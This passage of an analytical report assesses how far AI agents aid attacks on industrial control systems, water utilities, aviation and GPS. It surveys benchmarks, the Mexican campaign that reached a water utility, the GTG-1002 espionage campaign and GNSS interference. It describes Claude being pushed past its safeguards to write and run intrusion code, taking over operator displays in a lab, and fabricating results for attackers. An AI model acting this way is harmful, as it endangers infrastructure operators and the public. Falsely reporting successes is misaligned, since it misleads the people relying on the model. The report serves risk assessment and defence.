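The overall scores reflect the agents' ability to read data more than their ability to attack, since 60 of the 81 tasks involve only files and recordings. Without specialised tools, GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on the configuration files and 60 per cent on the live device. The agents could use substation terminology and could usually list what a device contained. They often failed when they had to change something specific, for instance by trying to alter read-only values. Some repeated a failed step when the device returned an unfamiliar reply or none.

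The specialised tools removed much of this difficulty. Qwen3.5's score on the live tasks more than tripled with no change to the model. Someone who understands substations has to write such tools, but only once, and people with less knowledge can then use them. A model's score with general tools may therefore underestimate what it could do for an organised group with one specialist.

A live task generally counted as solved once the emulated device's internal state had changed. The device was not connected to a grid, so agents did not have to overcome a physical response like that of the water and heat in PLCBench. The nearest equivalent in PLCBench is making a relevant change to the controller, and agents also did that almost every time once they could read its data. Keppler and colleagues caution that software copies cannot replace tests on manufacturers' own devices, and they plan to move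 some of the tasks to real hardware.

### Booz Allen's model factory

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm and government contractor, tested language models on a longer part of an attack. It built a mock factory in an isolated laboratory in Virginia, with hundreds of IT and operational technology (OT) devices, real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that the models met all eight of the firm's objectives. In the last scenario, a model found the arm, gained administrative control of it and moved it.

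The most widely quoted figure comes from *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), which reports that in one run the models went from a breach of the network's outer edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. That gives a security team very little time to notice an intrusion, find out what is happening and respond. However, the figure comes from a single run and leaves out whatever an attacker would need to do before reaching the outer edge.

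Booz Allen told the models where the sections of the network began and ended and gave them general directions, but no technical documents. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek account of the October report, adds that the firm used two unnamed leading models and that the findings are preliminary. The models also needed a person's approval before they exploited any weakness or did anything with a physical effect, so the test does not show what they would have done unsupervised. If the reviewer rejected bad ideas as well as preventing accidents, the review would also have improved the models' results.

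Some of the best evidence concerns recovery from mistakes. In one scenario, a model tried to alter the screens that operators use to watch the plant, but it edited the wrong version and nothing changed. It then worked out which version the control room was using and took over the display on its second try. It also found that a single server held open connections to 14 devices, including every controller it had identified, and concluded from this that it could command the controllers and "make the operator screens lie" at the same time. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model inferred this, and that no operator was deceived in the test.

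Firewalls, barriers between network sections and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a setting on the equipment prevented the model from starting the motor remotely. The models often found a way around these protections, but each workaround takes time and gives defenders another chance to notice. The laboratory tests don't show how many workarounds an intruder could try before being caught in a factory with an alert security team.

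The models did little that a skilled engineer could not have done, according to Help Net Security, but in one run they combined work that would normally take several specialists days. If that is right, the main gain is in speed and in the range of expertise available to one attacker. Measuring that gain would require human teams to attempt the same scenarios. The security firm Forescout used Claude to adapt a known attack to an industrial controller in a test environment, but saw significant hurdles to repeating this without human guidance, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

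Defenders can also work faster. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory, used its ALOHA system to strengthen a simulated water treatment plant's defences against an attack of more than 100 steps. PNNL (2026) reports that the work took three hours, whereas reconstructing such an attack would usually take weeks. Even when defenders find a weakness faster, they often have to wait until the plant can stop before they can repair industrial equipment.

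### Frenos and the 90 per cent figure

Frenos, an American security company, ran the largest of these studies by number of tests and reported what may be the most easily misread result. It tested ten unnamed models on attacks against water and electricity systems, using information it supplied and simulated environments. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* gives the breakdown:

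13,884 single decisions + 2,520 complete attack plans + 576 simulated runs = 16,980 tests

The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts. Planning tests made up about 15 per cent of all the tests. The rate does not measure how many attacks succeeded, and it does not cover the 576 simulated runs, which come closer to carrying out an attack.

Frenos noted that the models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. Either mistake could stop a real attack, so a "workable" plan is not necessarily one that an attacker could follow to the end. PLCBench shows that attacks can also fail after planning. Even with access to the controller and a relevant change already made, agents failed to sustain the effect 45 per cent of the time. Frenos also said that its study did not show that models can choose targets or carry out attacks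 without human direction.

The results for open-weight models are harder to interpret. The best foreign one produced workable plans in 36.2 per cent of attempts and the best American one in 5.2 per cent, both far behind the leading commercial models. But in CritBench the open-weight Qwen3.5 came within ten percentage points of GPT-5.1, and AISI's comparison in July also found a fairly small gap. The open-weight models Frenos tested may have been older or smaller, or they may have been particularly weak at the planning tasks. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Frenos did not name the models, so the low scores are a poor reason to dismiss the risk from open-weight models.

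### Comparing the four tests

| Test | What the models received | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLCBench | Network access to a real controller, a description of the process and live readings | A harmful state in a simulated process for 30 seconds | 75 of 240 attempts |
| CritBench | Files, recorded traffic or access to an emulated device | A correct answer or a changed state in the device | 43 to 86% of tasks, depending on the model |
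| Booz Allen | Boundaries of the network sections, general directions, and human approval at risky steps | Objectives set by the firm, such as moving a robotic arm | All 8 objectives |
| Frenos | Information about the target, and simulated environments | For the headline figure, a workable plan | 89.5 to 92.9% for the three best models |

Only PLCBench required a lasting effect on a process, and its success rate is the lowest in the table. A robotic arm normally moves when it receives a valid command, but a heated tank has a controller working to bring it back to normal. Booz Allen's eight out of eight and PLCBench's 31 per cent can therefore both be accurate. PLCBench's figure is also the share of attempts that succeeded, while Booz Allen's is the number of objectives met, regardless of how many tries each one took.

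Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject. Booz Allen's *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises security monitoring and the Virginia laboratory, and CIO Influence carries promotional material for Frenos's AI agent and its analysis of attack routes through OT networks. This doesn't make the results wrong, and security firms have equipment and experience that few universities can match. But each firm designed its own test and withheld the names of the models, so nobody else can repeat the work exactly. The two academic studies describe their scoring in detail and name every model, so their numbers deserve more weight, even though their setups are narrower.

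None of the four tests covers an entire attack on a working plant. PLCBench starts after the intruder has reached the controller. An attacker at a Mexican water utility did not get that far, even though a model had helped to look for a way in. Multiplying the studies' success rates together would not give the success rate of an entire attack, because the studies used different targets and models and gave the models different help.

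### Radar, navigation and weather equipment

These four studies used tanks, heaters, substations, a model factory, and water and power systems. None included a radar, a navigation aid or a weather station, so their results apply to aviation only to the extent that its equipment is similar.

The laboratory results should carry over fairly well to an airport's pumps, heating and electrical supply, which work much the same way as they do elsewhere. But losing one of these would not by itself stop air traffic controllers from seeing the traffic.

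Getting a radar to respond at all is probably harder than getting a response from the devices in PLCBench. Agents in that study could use publicly available software for communicating with industrial controllers, yet three of the five models never managed to communicate with two of the devices. Radars and navigation aids are much rarer than factory controllers, so models have probably learned less about them, and fewer ready-made tools exist. CritBench is a reason not to rely on these obstacles, because a specialist's tools made up for much of what the models lacked in that study.

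An intruder who has gained access might find a radar easier to disturb than a tank. A radar's computers turn echoes and transponder replies into positions, and the display shows the positions it receives. No physical quantity, such as a water level or temperature, corrects a false position, but other information can contradict it, such as a second radar covering the same area, the pilot's radio report or the air traffic controller's knowledge of where the aircraft was a minute ago. PLCBench measured how well a process resists interference, but none of the four studies measured how quickly people notice that two sources disagree.

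Booz Allen's work on operator screens is the closest of these results to that problem. The model took over the whole display, which anyone in the room would notice, and air traffic controllers who know a display has failed can switch to backup procedures. A believable false picture would be more dangerous, but producing one requires knowing how traffic normally moves as well as having access to the computer.

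Automatic weather stations resemble industrial equipment because they consist of sensors and small computers, but a false reading from one station still has to pass a comparison with readings from nearby stations. Forecasts come from ordinary computers, so AISI's tests on office networks are a better guide to attacks on those computers than any test on a PLC.

Experiments on industrial controllers have some bearing on attacks against the ground stations that monitor and command navigation satellites, because networked computers control physical equipment there, as they do in a factory. The experiments have no bearing on jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation, which take place between a transmitter and a receiver's antenna.

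## Real intrusions in which models took part

Outsiders studying a real intrusion have to work from what the attacker left behind or from the model developer's own records. They don't have the complete record that a laboratory test provides, in which researchers also decide what the agent receives at the start. Two cases come with a fair amount of published detail: a hacking campaign in Mexico that reached a water utility, and an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A third, an American government warning about AI-written scripts for industrial controllers, has much less.

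### The campaign in Mexico

Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026 an attacker broke into a series of Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the intrusions while testing new ways to observe hackers online. Its researchers found material the attacker had left publicly accessible, including long conversations with Claude. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026) gives Gambit's list of victims, which includes the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility.

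Gambit estimated the theft at 150 gigabytes, including documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million records cannot each belong to a different living taxpayer.

The attacker used two commercial products, Claude Code (a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer) and GPT-4.1 (an OpenAI model from 2025). More than 1,000 written requests from the attacker led to more than 5,000 commands, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026). This is about five commands per request, so the attacker was still giving instructions frequently. Gambit estimated that Claude generated and executed about 75 per cent of the remote hacking activity, but told Cybersecurity Dive that the attacker breached several of the victims manually.

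The attacker decided what to look for, mainly the identities of government employees, and asked Claude where else such records might be. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them and ran the programs on the victims' networks. GPT-4.1 read the stolen data and turned it into 2,597 reports covering 305 internal servers. The attacker then gave the reports to Claude to plan the next steps. Sorting data from hundreds of servers would normally take a team of people a long time, and a model needs no hacking skill to do it.

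Claude did not always cooperate. It questioned whether the work was legitimate, asked for proof of authorisation and declined to write some tools. It once objected to deleting records of the intrusion, because an honest security tester has to document what they do. The attacker needed about 40 minutes to get past the safeguards at the start, and Claude still refused some requests after that.

### How Claude singled out an industrial system

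Gambit asked Dragos, an American company specialising in operational technology (OT) security, to examine the intrusion at the water utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, most of them attack scripts the models had written. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, gives the sequence of events.

The attacker had a foothold in the utility's office network by January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about the internal network. One of the servers Claude found ran a management platform that connects industrial equipment to the office network and lets staff monitor and control the equipment from a web page. Claude recognised the platform as a route to the utility's operational technology (OT), rated it a valuable target and began to look for a way in. Dragos found that the model identified this connection within hours of gaining access to the office network.

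The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and, as far as Dragos could tell, knew little about it. The attacker had put Claude to work on the network and told it to find out what was there, but nobody told it to look for industrial systems or explained why this server was more important than the others. Accounts of the case use "unasked" in this sense, and do not mean that Claude started an attack on its own initiative.

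Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation and ran a large automated attempt to guess the platform's password. None of the guesses worked, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the attacker had entered the OT network. Dragos does not explain in its public account why the guesses failed. Claude may not have tried the right password, or some other control may have blocked the attempts. The difference matters to other utilities because, in the first case, a weaker password would have let the attacker in.

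Dragos describes the route that Claude developed as a "viable access pathway" to the OT, which is generous because the route ended at a login page that Claude did not get past. A correct password would not have been enough to cause damage either, since most attempts in PLCBench failed even though the agents had network access to the controller.

The more important finding is that Claude could explain what an unfamiliar server was for and why it might matter. An attacker working alone who had come for identity records might well have ignored it. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* points out that far more attackers know their way around office networks than around industrial equipment. Models could therefore draw ordinary data thieves towards industrial systems they would otherwise have overlooked.

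Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that the case showed attackers no longer need specialised knowledge of industrial systems. The events in Monterrey support his claim about recognising and researching such systems, but provide no evidence about operating them, because the attacker never got the chance.

Dragos also reports that Claude wrote all of the roughly 17,000 lines of the main program used inside the victim's network, and revised it whenever something failed. A second program, for controlling the machines the attacker had taken over, went from a basic version to a dependable one within two days. Dragos estimates that the models reduced days or weeks of such work to hours. The methods were well known and publicly documented. WaterISAC, the American water sector's body for sharing security information, likewise says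 in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that attacks of this kind are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated, but that common weaknesses have become easier and faster to exploit.

Most of the advice for defenders that follows from this case is old. Utilities should replace default and weak passwords, require more than a password for remote access and separate the office network from the industrial one. Dragos also recommends monitoring traffic inside the industrial network, because prevention will sometimes fail. Dragos sells software that does this, so it has an interest in giving this advice, but the case still supports it, since a long series of failed logins on an industrial management page is easy to notice if someone is watching.

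### What the recovered material can and cannot prove

Investigators of an intrusion normally have to infer the attacker's intentions from traces on the victim's machines. Gambit had the attacker's requests, the model's replies and the resulting scripts, which are good evidence of who proposed what. For example, the claim that Claude picked out the industrial platform unprompted is true only if the attacker had not mentioned such systems earlier, and the people who hold the conversations can check that.

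The material covers only what the attacker kept in one place, so it may omit work done by hand, on other machines or with other models. Dragos reports no evidence that the OT network was breached, which does not prove that it was not. But an attacker who had breached it would probably have kept using the same tools and left traces in the same files, so Dragos's conclusion is still the most likely one.

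A conversation with a model is also weak evidence of what happened on the targeted systems, because Claude may have reported a success that had not occurred. The victims' records would be the best check, and three of the alleged victims dispute Gambit's account. The tax authority told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star, that it had reviewed its access logs and found no sign of a breach. The electoral institute said it had identified no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco said that only federal networks had been affected. An organisation can miss an intrusion or prefer not to admit one, and Gambit, as a young security company, benefits from a dramatic discovery. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, which is good evidence that someone misused Claude but doesn't establish how much data the attacker took from each organisation.

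OpenAI said that its tools refused the attacker's attempts to use them in ways that broke its rules, but Gambit attributes thousands of reports to GPT-4.1. Both accounts could be true if the model refused requests that were plainly about hacking but processed stolen documents that looked like ordinary office data. Neither company has confirmed this.

The sources also differ on smaller points. Gambit counts nine government agencies among the victims, while Dragos counts 11 government organisations plus the utility. Live Science describes a small group of attackers, and The Star describes a single attacker. These differences don't change the sequence of events at the utility, but they are a reason to treat the totals for the whole campaign as approximate.

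The files also cannot show how the attacker would have fared without a model. Claude's 75 per cent is a share of activity, which does not measure uplift. The uplift would be small if the attacker could have run much the same commands with existing hacking software, but far greater than 75 per cent suggests if the attacker would have given up after the first failed script. Dragos's comparison with the usual pace of such work suggests a substantial gain in speed, but it is based on the firm's experience, not measurements.

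### GTG-1002: espionage at 30 organisations

The Mexican attacker seems to have been an opportunist. A few months earlier, a better organised group had built a system for running Claude against many targets at once. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to GTG-1002, its label for a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, then spent ten days mapping its extent, banning accounts and notifying organisations the group had attacked.

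The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number. If a handful means five, the group broke into about one in six of its targets.

Human operators chose the targets. A program written by the group divided the work into tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, which examined the targets' networks, looked for and tested weaknesses, and sorted the stolen data. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the move from examining a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take.

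Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical" work by itself. It based this on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, several a second. No person can work that fast, so the pace is strong evidence that software ran most of the individual steps.

It's weaker support for a particular percentage, because the result depends on what one counts. Anthropic gives two examples of how the working time was divided:

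| Part of the operation | Claude | Human operator | Operator's share of the combined time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 1–14% |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1–14% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Its lower end uses the operator's shortest time and Claude's longest, and its upper end uses the operator's longest and Claude's shortest. Anthropic puts the human share of effort across the whole operation higher, at 10 to 20 per cent, probably because people also had to select targets and start each campaign. The human share would be larger still if it counted only the decisions the attack could not have continued without. Claude's share of 80 to 90 per cent cannot be compared with Gambit's 75 per cent for Mexico because the two companies measured different things.

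Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to spend time checking its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A program can catch some of these errors immediately, for example by testing a password with a login attempt. It may take a person who knows the target to judge whether a document is secret or whether an altered record has had the intended effect. The models in this case are more than a year old. The newer models that solved Zero Energy tested their own assumptions, so false reports may have become less of a problem for attackers, but no published case measures this.

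### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security specialists questioned the report soon after it appeared. According to CyberScoop, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could search for in their own networks, and that the techniques it described were all already available. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the researcher Daniel Card dismissed the disclosure as marketing. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that these attackers could have got far more out of the models than everyone else does.

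The missing indicators are the most serious of these problems. Without them, nobody outside Anthropic, the victims and the authorities can confirm the central claims: the number of intrusions, the link to China and the share of the work that Claude did. Anthropic had a reason to withhold some of this information, because it could have exposed victims.

Beaumont is right that the techniques were familiar, and Anthropic says so too. It reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools and developed little itself beyond the software that connected those tools to Claude. Anthropic presents the degree of automation as new. Defenders who can detect the tools can do so whether a person or a model is giving the commands, but they may have to respond faster and to several intrusions at once.

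The suspicion that Anthropic's report is marketing has some basis, because the report recommends AI for defence and notes that the company's own investigators used Claude. But the company also disclosed that a foreign intelligence operation had used Claude for attacks and that Claude had invented results, which reflects badly on its product.

The Mexican case is relevant to Tentler's objection because another attacker got Claude to do a great deal of technical work, and this time outside investigators had copies of the conversations. The case makes an operation like GTG-1002 more believable, although the Mexican files confirm none of its details.

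### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, announced a warning about programmable logic controllers (PLCs) made by the German company Siemens. It issued the advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), with the FBI, the Department of Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency and CISA, which is responsible for the security of American infrastructure.

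The agencies state that unnamed attackers are using AI to write scripts that target these controllers in the United States. The scripts resemble legitimate monitoring software and can read and change what a controller has stored. The attackers look for poorly protected controllers that are reachable from the internet, such as those with default logins or missing updates.

The agencies write that this "is not a theoretical risk" and that the attackers have already read from and written to controllers. They say the attackers are likely studying targets, refining the scripts and preparing for later disruption. They do not report any plant stoppages, harm to people or broken equipment, and they name no victim.

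The agencies do not explain in the advisory how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may have recovered conversations, as Gambit did, or inferred it from the code, which would be less certain because people and models can write very similar code. The agencies also say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to attack industrial equipment. They give no measurements, though Dragos reached a similar view of the time saved in Monterrey.

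Some secondary accounts go further than the advisory. Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs* attributes the activity to criminals, but the agencies do not identify the attackers as criminals or as a foreign state. "Crack" also suggests that the code defeated strong protection, while the advisory is mostly about controllers that had little protection. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, is more careful, describing reconnaissance, development and testing but no confirmed destructive attacks.

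A write operation changes something in a controller that may be running a real process, so treating the activity as harmless looking around would be just as misleading.

The August advisory is separate from an earlier one, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (April 2026), in which American agencies attributed attacks on Rockwell Automation controllers to Iranian-affiliated actors. The August advisory concerns a different manufacturer's controllers and does not name the attackers' affiliation, so it gives no grounds for saying that Iran is behind the AI-written scripts.

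The recommended defences would work no matter who or what wrote the scripts. Owners should find out which controllers they have, take them off the public internet, install updates and set passwords. They should also look for controller changes that match no work order and for connections made when no engineer is on duty. The agencies particularly warn owners who let outside contractors connect remotely, because they may not realise their equipment is exposed.

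### How representative the known cases are

The Star also mentions a finding by Amazon researchers that a small group of hackers used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls (devices that filter traffic at the edge of a network) in dozens of countries. The number of intrusions that have gone unnoticed is unknown.

How intrusions are discovered affects which ones the public hears about. Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, concludes in its *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) that every operation it documents came to light through an attacker's mistake or a model developer's monitoring, and none through the victims' own defences. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 by monitoring the use of Claude, and the Mexican campaign became known because the attacker left files in the open.

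A careful attacker running an open-weight model on a private computer would avoid both kinds of discovery. Claude's prominence in the known cases is therefore poor evidence that attackers prefer it, since a developer that investigates misuse and publishes the results will appear in more reports. The known attackers may also be less careful or less lucky than average.

An agent can reach a real system without a criminal's involvement if a developer runs a test or training session that is not fully cut off from the internet. If the agent gets in, the incident is evidence of ability, because the software is real and its owner has not prepared it for a test. A cyber range can only imitate those conditions. For a defender, the damage may be just as real as in a deliberate attack.

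However, it is not evidence of criminal use. The developer supplies the model, the computing power and the task, and may have switched off safeguards or be using a model that the public cannot obtain. Whether a criminal could do the same with that model depends on access and on those safeguards.

### Aviation, satellite navigation and weather services

None of the victims named in these cases is an airline, an airport, an air traffic control provider, a satellite navigation operator or a weather service. The August advisory lists the main target sectors as manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial facilities, and does not include transport. The cases therefore provide no confirmed example of a model taking part in an attack on the systems that aviation uses for position, weather or surveillance.

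The lack of a named case does not rule one out, because Anthropic did not name the organisations that GTG-1002 attacked, and an intrusion at an airport, like any other, might never be discovered or made public. Attackers have disrupted aviation without any known use of AI, so the absence of a named case may be due more to these attackers' choice of targets than to the sector's defences.

The Monterrey intrusion is probably the most relevant of the three to airports and weather services. These organisations have office networks with staff accounts, old servers and links to specialised equipment that few outsiders would recognise. An intruder looking for passenger or employee records could give a model the same broad instruction to survey the network, and the model might identify a server that handles weather readings or flight data. Getting further would depend on the barrier between the office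 network and the specialised equipment, as it did at the water utility, and then on the equipment itself.

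## GPS: radio interference and the ground control system

Airliners lose satellite signals every day because of radio transmitters on the ground and at sea. This interference affects only receivers within range of a transmitter, and causing it requires neither a language model nor access to a computer network. An attack on the network of computers and antennas that commands the GPS satellites would require hacking skill, which models increasingly have, and could send false data to receivers all over the world. Nearly all the public evidence concerns radio interference.

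### Why the signal is easy to disturb

A GPS signal has travelled at least 20,200 kilometres by the time it reaches an aircraft, and it is very weak. In open space, radio signals weaken with the square of the distance:

strength at the antenna ∝ transmitter's power / distance²

A transmitter 200 kilometres from an aircraft is about 100 times closer than a satellite overhead, so at the same power its signal arrives about 10,000 times stronger. Aircraft are also more exposed than receivers near the ground, where hills, buildings and the curve of the earth block distant transmitters. From an altitude of 10 kilometres, the line of sight to the surface of the sea extends about 350 kilometres.

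Spoofing works because most civil receivers cannot verify who sent a signal. *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025) notes that civil GNSS signals have a public format and usually lack authentication (a digital proof of origin). Unless a receiver has some other check, it treats a well-formed false signal like a real one.

*Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (Clements, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes the common form of spoofing as a broadcast that deceives every receiver in a wide area. This method is crude because it usually makes a receiver's position or clock jump suddenly, which a basic check can detect. Deceiving one chosen aircraft without its crew noticing is much harder, because the attacker has to track the aircraft precisely and match its movement in real time. Such attacks are expensive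 and rare. The spoofing that airlines have met recently appears to be the broadcast kind, which still causes trouble because many older receivers lack even basic checks.

### How often aircraft lose the signal

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, collects flight data from more than 300 operators. In December 2025 it expected 59 GPS losses per 1,000 flights for that year, up from 31 in 2022, according to Telangana Today's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025). IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), published two months later, gives a slightly lower figure for 2025, which is still provisional because reports of losses can arrive late.

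| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from August) | 28.1 | – |
| 2022 | 30.9 | +10% |
| 2023 | 39.9 | +29% |
| 2024 | 56.1 | +41% |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 | +2% |

The rate of GPS signal loss per flight rose by 85 per cent between 2022 and 2025, but it had almost levelled off by the end. Growth in traffic cannot explain the rise, because the rate is per flight. A change in which airlines contribute data might explain part of it, since some fly near conflict zones far more often than others, and the 2022 figure comes from relatively few flights. Not every loss is an attack, as IATA also lists solar storms and reflected signals among the causes.

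This series is a poor measure of spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may keep reporting a position. IATA is still developing a way to count such cases. EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during the approach to landing, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which quotes the magazine Aviation Week. The foundation also quotes an estimate that actual occurrences are 50 times the number of reports. That would mean about 300,000 a year, but the foundation gives no basis for the multiplier, and it campaigns for backups to GPS. The roughly 1,500 reported incidents during approach are the more worrying figure, because a crew near the ground has little time to sort out conflicting instruments.

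### Where it happens and who causes it

EASA publishes a weekly list of the most affected blocks of airspace. The list for the week to 25 November 2026 has 43 entries. Ankara is first, followed by the Emirates, Yangon, Lahore and Jeddah, and many of the others are around the Baltic and Black Seas or in Russia. IATA's data also show losses in parts of Brazil, Argentina, South Africa and the North Atlantic.

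EASA compiles the list mainly from the aircraft's own ADS-B broadcasts, which include a score from 0 to 11 for the reliability of the position. It looks for areas where several aircraft's scores went from good to bad during the flight, with 7 as the dividing line. To find spoofing, it looks for reported positions that imply impossible speeds, such as a move of 100 kilometres in one second.

IATA says militaries are the largest source of deliberate interference that seriously affects civil aviation. Nick Careen, who oversees operations and safety at IATA, told reporters that airlines were "just bystanders" to military activity around conflict zones. Clements and colleagues also think the affected airliners are probably unintended targets. Estonia and Finland blame Russia for jamming in their region, and Russia denies it, according to *Senator warns FAA over insecure air traffic control links*.

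Much smaller actors can also cause interference. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) describes how a truck driver accidentally disturbed a GPS-based system at Newark airport in 2012 while driving past. The RNT Foundation argues that terrorists, criminals or individuals with a grievance could easily spoof signals, though it names no case of one of them doing this to an airliner. Language models might help make such people more capable.

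### What crews lose and what they use instead

When an aircraft loses a reliable GNSS position, other systems can fail too. According to IATA, the terrain warning system may stop working or give false pull-up warnings. The aircraft may also lose ADS-B, runway overrun warnings and the text link with controllers. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that a significant number of receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover after interference. An airliner flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers 400 kilometres in that time, so it can leave the affected area and still reach its destination without GNSS.

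The inertial system needs no outside signal, but its small errors add up, typically to a few kilometres over an hour. An error of that size is tolerable at cruising altitude but too large for finding a runway. Radio beacons on the ground let the crew correct the drift, and the instrument landing system guides the aircraft down. Where radar covers the area, a controller can also give the crew headings to fly.

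These methods worked on 9 November 2026, when interference spread over the Netherlands and neighbouring countries for about 20 minutes. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) cites a tracking site's count of about 50 affected aircraft, while UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) cites an analyst's figure of about 80. The interference disrupted satellite-based approaches, and seven flights bound for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport reported problems, but all seven landed safely. The Dutch air traffic control service considers jamming the likely cause. Analysts placed the possible source at sea, and six Russian-flagged vessels were in the wider area, but nobody has established that any of them was responsible.

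GPS interference can cause serious delays even when aircraft land safely. In 2022, interference around the Dallas airport confused controllers and delayed more than 230 departures. Pilots adjusted their routes using ground-based navigation and radar guidance. GAO attributes the interference to a spoofing attack but does not say who was responsible.

A fatal accident in New Mexico is harder to interpret. Before dawn on 14 May 2026, a medical aircraft hit a mountainside, killing all four people on board, after American military jamming had disrupted its GPS. The FAA had warned pilots about the jamming in advance. WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) reports that a controller gave the crew headings towards the airport and got the military to stop jamming. The pilots then said they could see the airport and would land visually, so controllers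 allowed the jamming to resume. The aircraft crashed shortly afterwards.

Investigators have not determined the cause. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, said that losing GPS should not result in losing an aircraft and that something else must have contributed. Steve Arroyo, another former airline pilot, said that conventional navigation may not keep an aircraft within the narrow margins that a GPS approach allows in difficult terrain. Both can be right, because a crew with a backup may still struggle to use it in the dark among mountains.

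### What a language model could add

Interfering with GNSS requires a sufficiently powerful transmitter in a suitable place, and a language model provides neither. The militaries behind most of today's interference already have engineers and equipment. Switching on a transmitter may also reveal its location. Tests of agents on cyber ranges don't measure whether an attacker can obtain a transmitter, place it well or avoid being located.

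The counterargument is that a model could reduce the knowledge an attacker needs. Someone who has the equipment may not understand it, and a model that explains theory and corrects software might help them get past mistakes that would otherwise end the attempt. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (Marata, Jaramillo-Civill and colleagues, 2025) partly attributes more sophisticated interference to the wide availability of cheap equipment. As equipment gets easier to obtain, lack of knowledge may become a more important obstacle.

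The need for hardware does not settle the matter by itself. For a person who wants to cause interference, the chance of succeeding is roughly

chance of obtaining and placing the equipment × chance of knowing how to use it

Suppose, for illustration, that one such person in ten could get the equipment and three in ten of those would know how to use it. Three in a hundred would then succeed. If a model raised the share who knew how to use it to six in ten, six in a hundred would succeed, even though the equipment was no easier to get. But if nine in ten of those with equipment already knew how to use it, even a model that taught all the rest could raise the number only from nine to ten in a hundred. The uplift therefore depends on how much people who can get the equipment already know.

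Militaries plainly know enough to interfere with GPS, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether individuals do. Some studies that combine language models with GNSS interference are defensive. *Multimodal-to-Text Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models Using Feature Embeddings* (2025) uses a model to describe interference that a receiver has recorded, and *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) uses a model that handles images and text to detect false signals. Neither addresses whether a model would help an attacker. A direct test would compare people with and without a model on the same task in a shielded laboratory, where no signal could reach a real receiver.

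Language models might add most to an attacker's knowledge of targeted spoofing, which is the most technically demanding attack. But better explanations would not give the attacker the means to track the aircraft. Crude interference requires less skill, so a model has less to add. Models will probably have a small effect on the interference that airlines meet now, but their effect on individuals who have equipment and little training is less certain.

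### The system that commands the satellites

The GPS control system tracks the satellites, calculates the errors in their orbits and clocks, and sends them corrections and commands. The US Space Force runs it with a system called the Architecture Evolution Plan (AEP). A separate system handles launches, faults and the disposal of old satellites.

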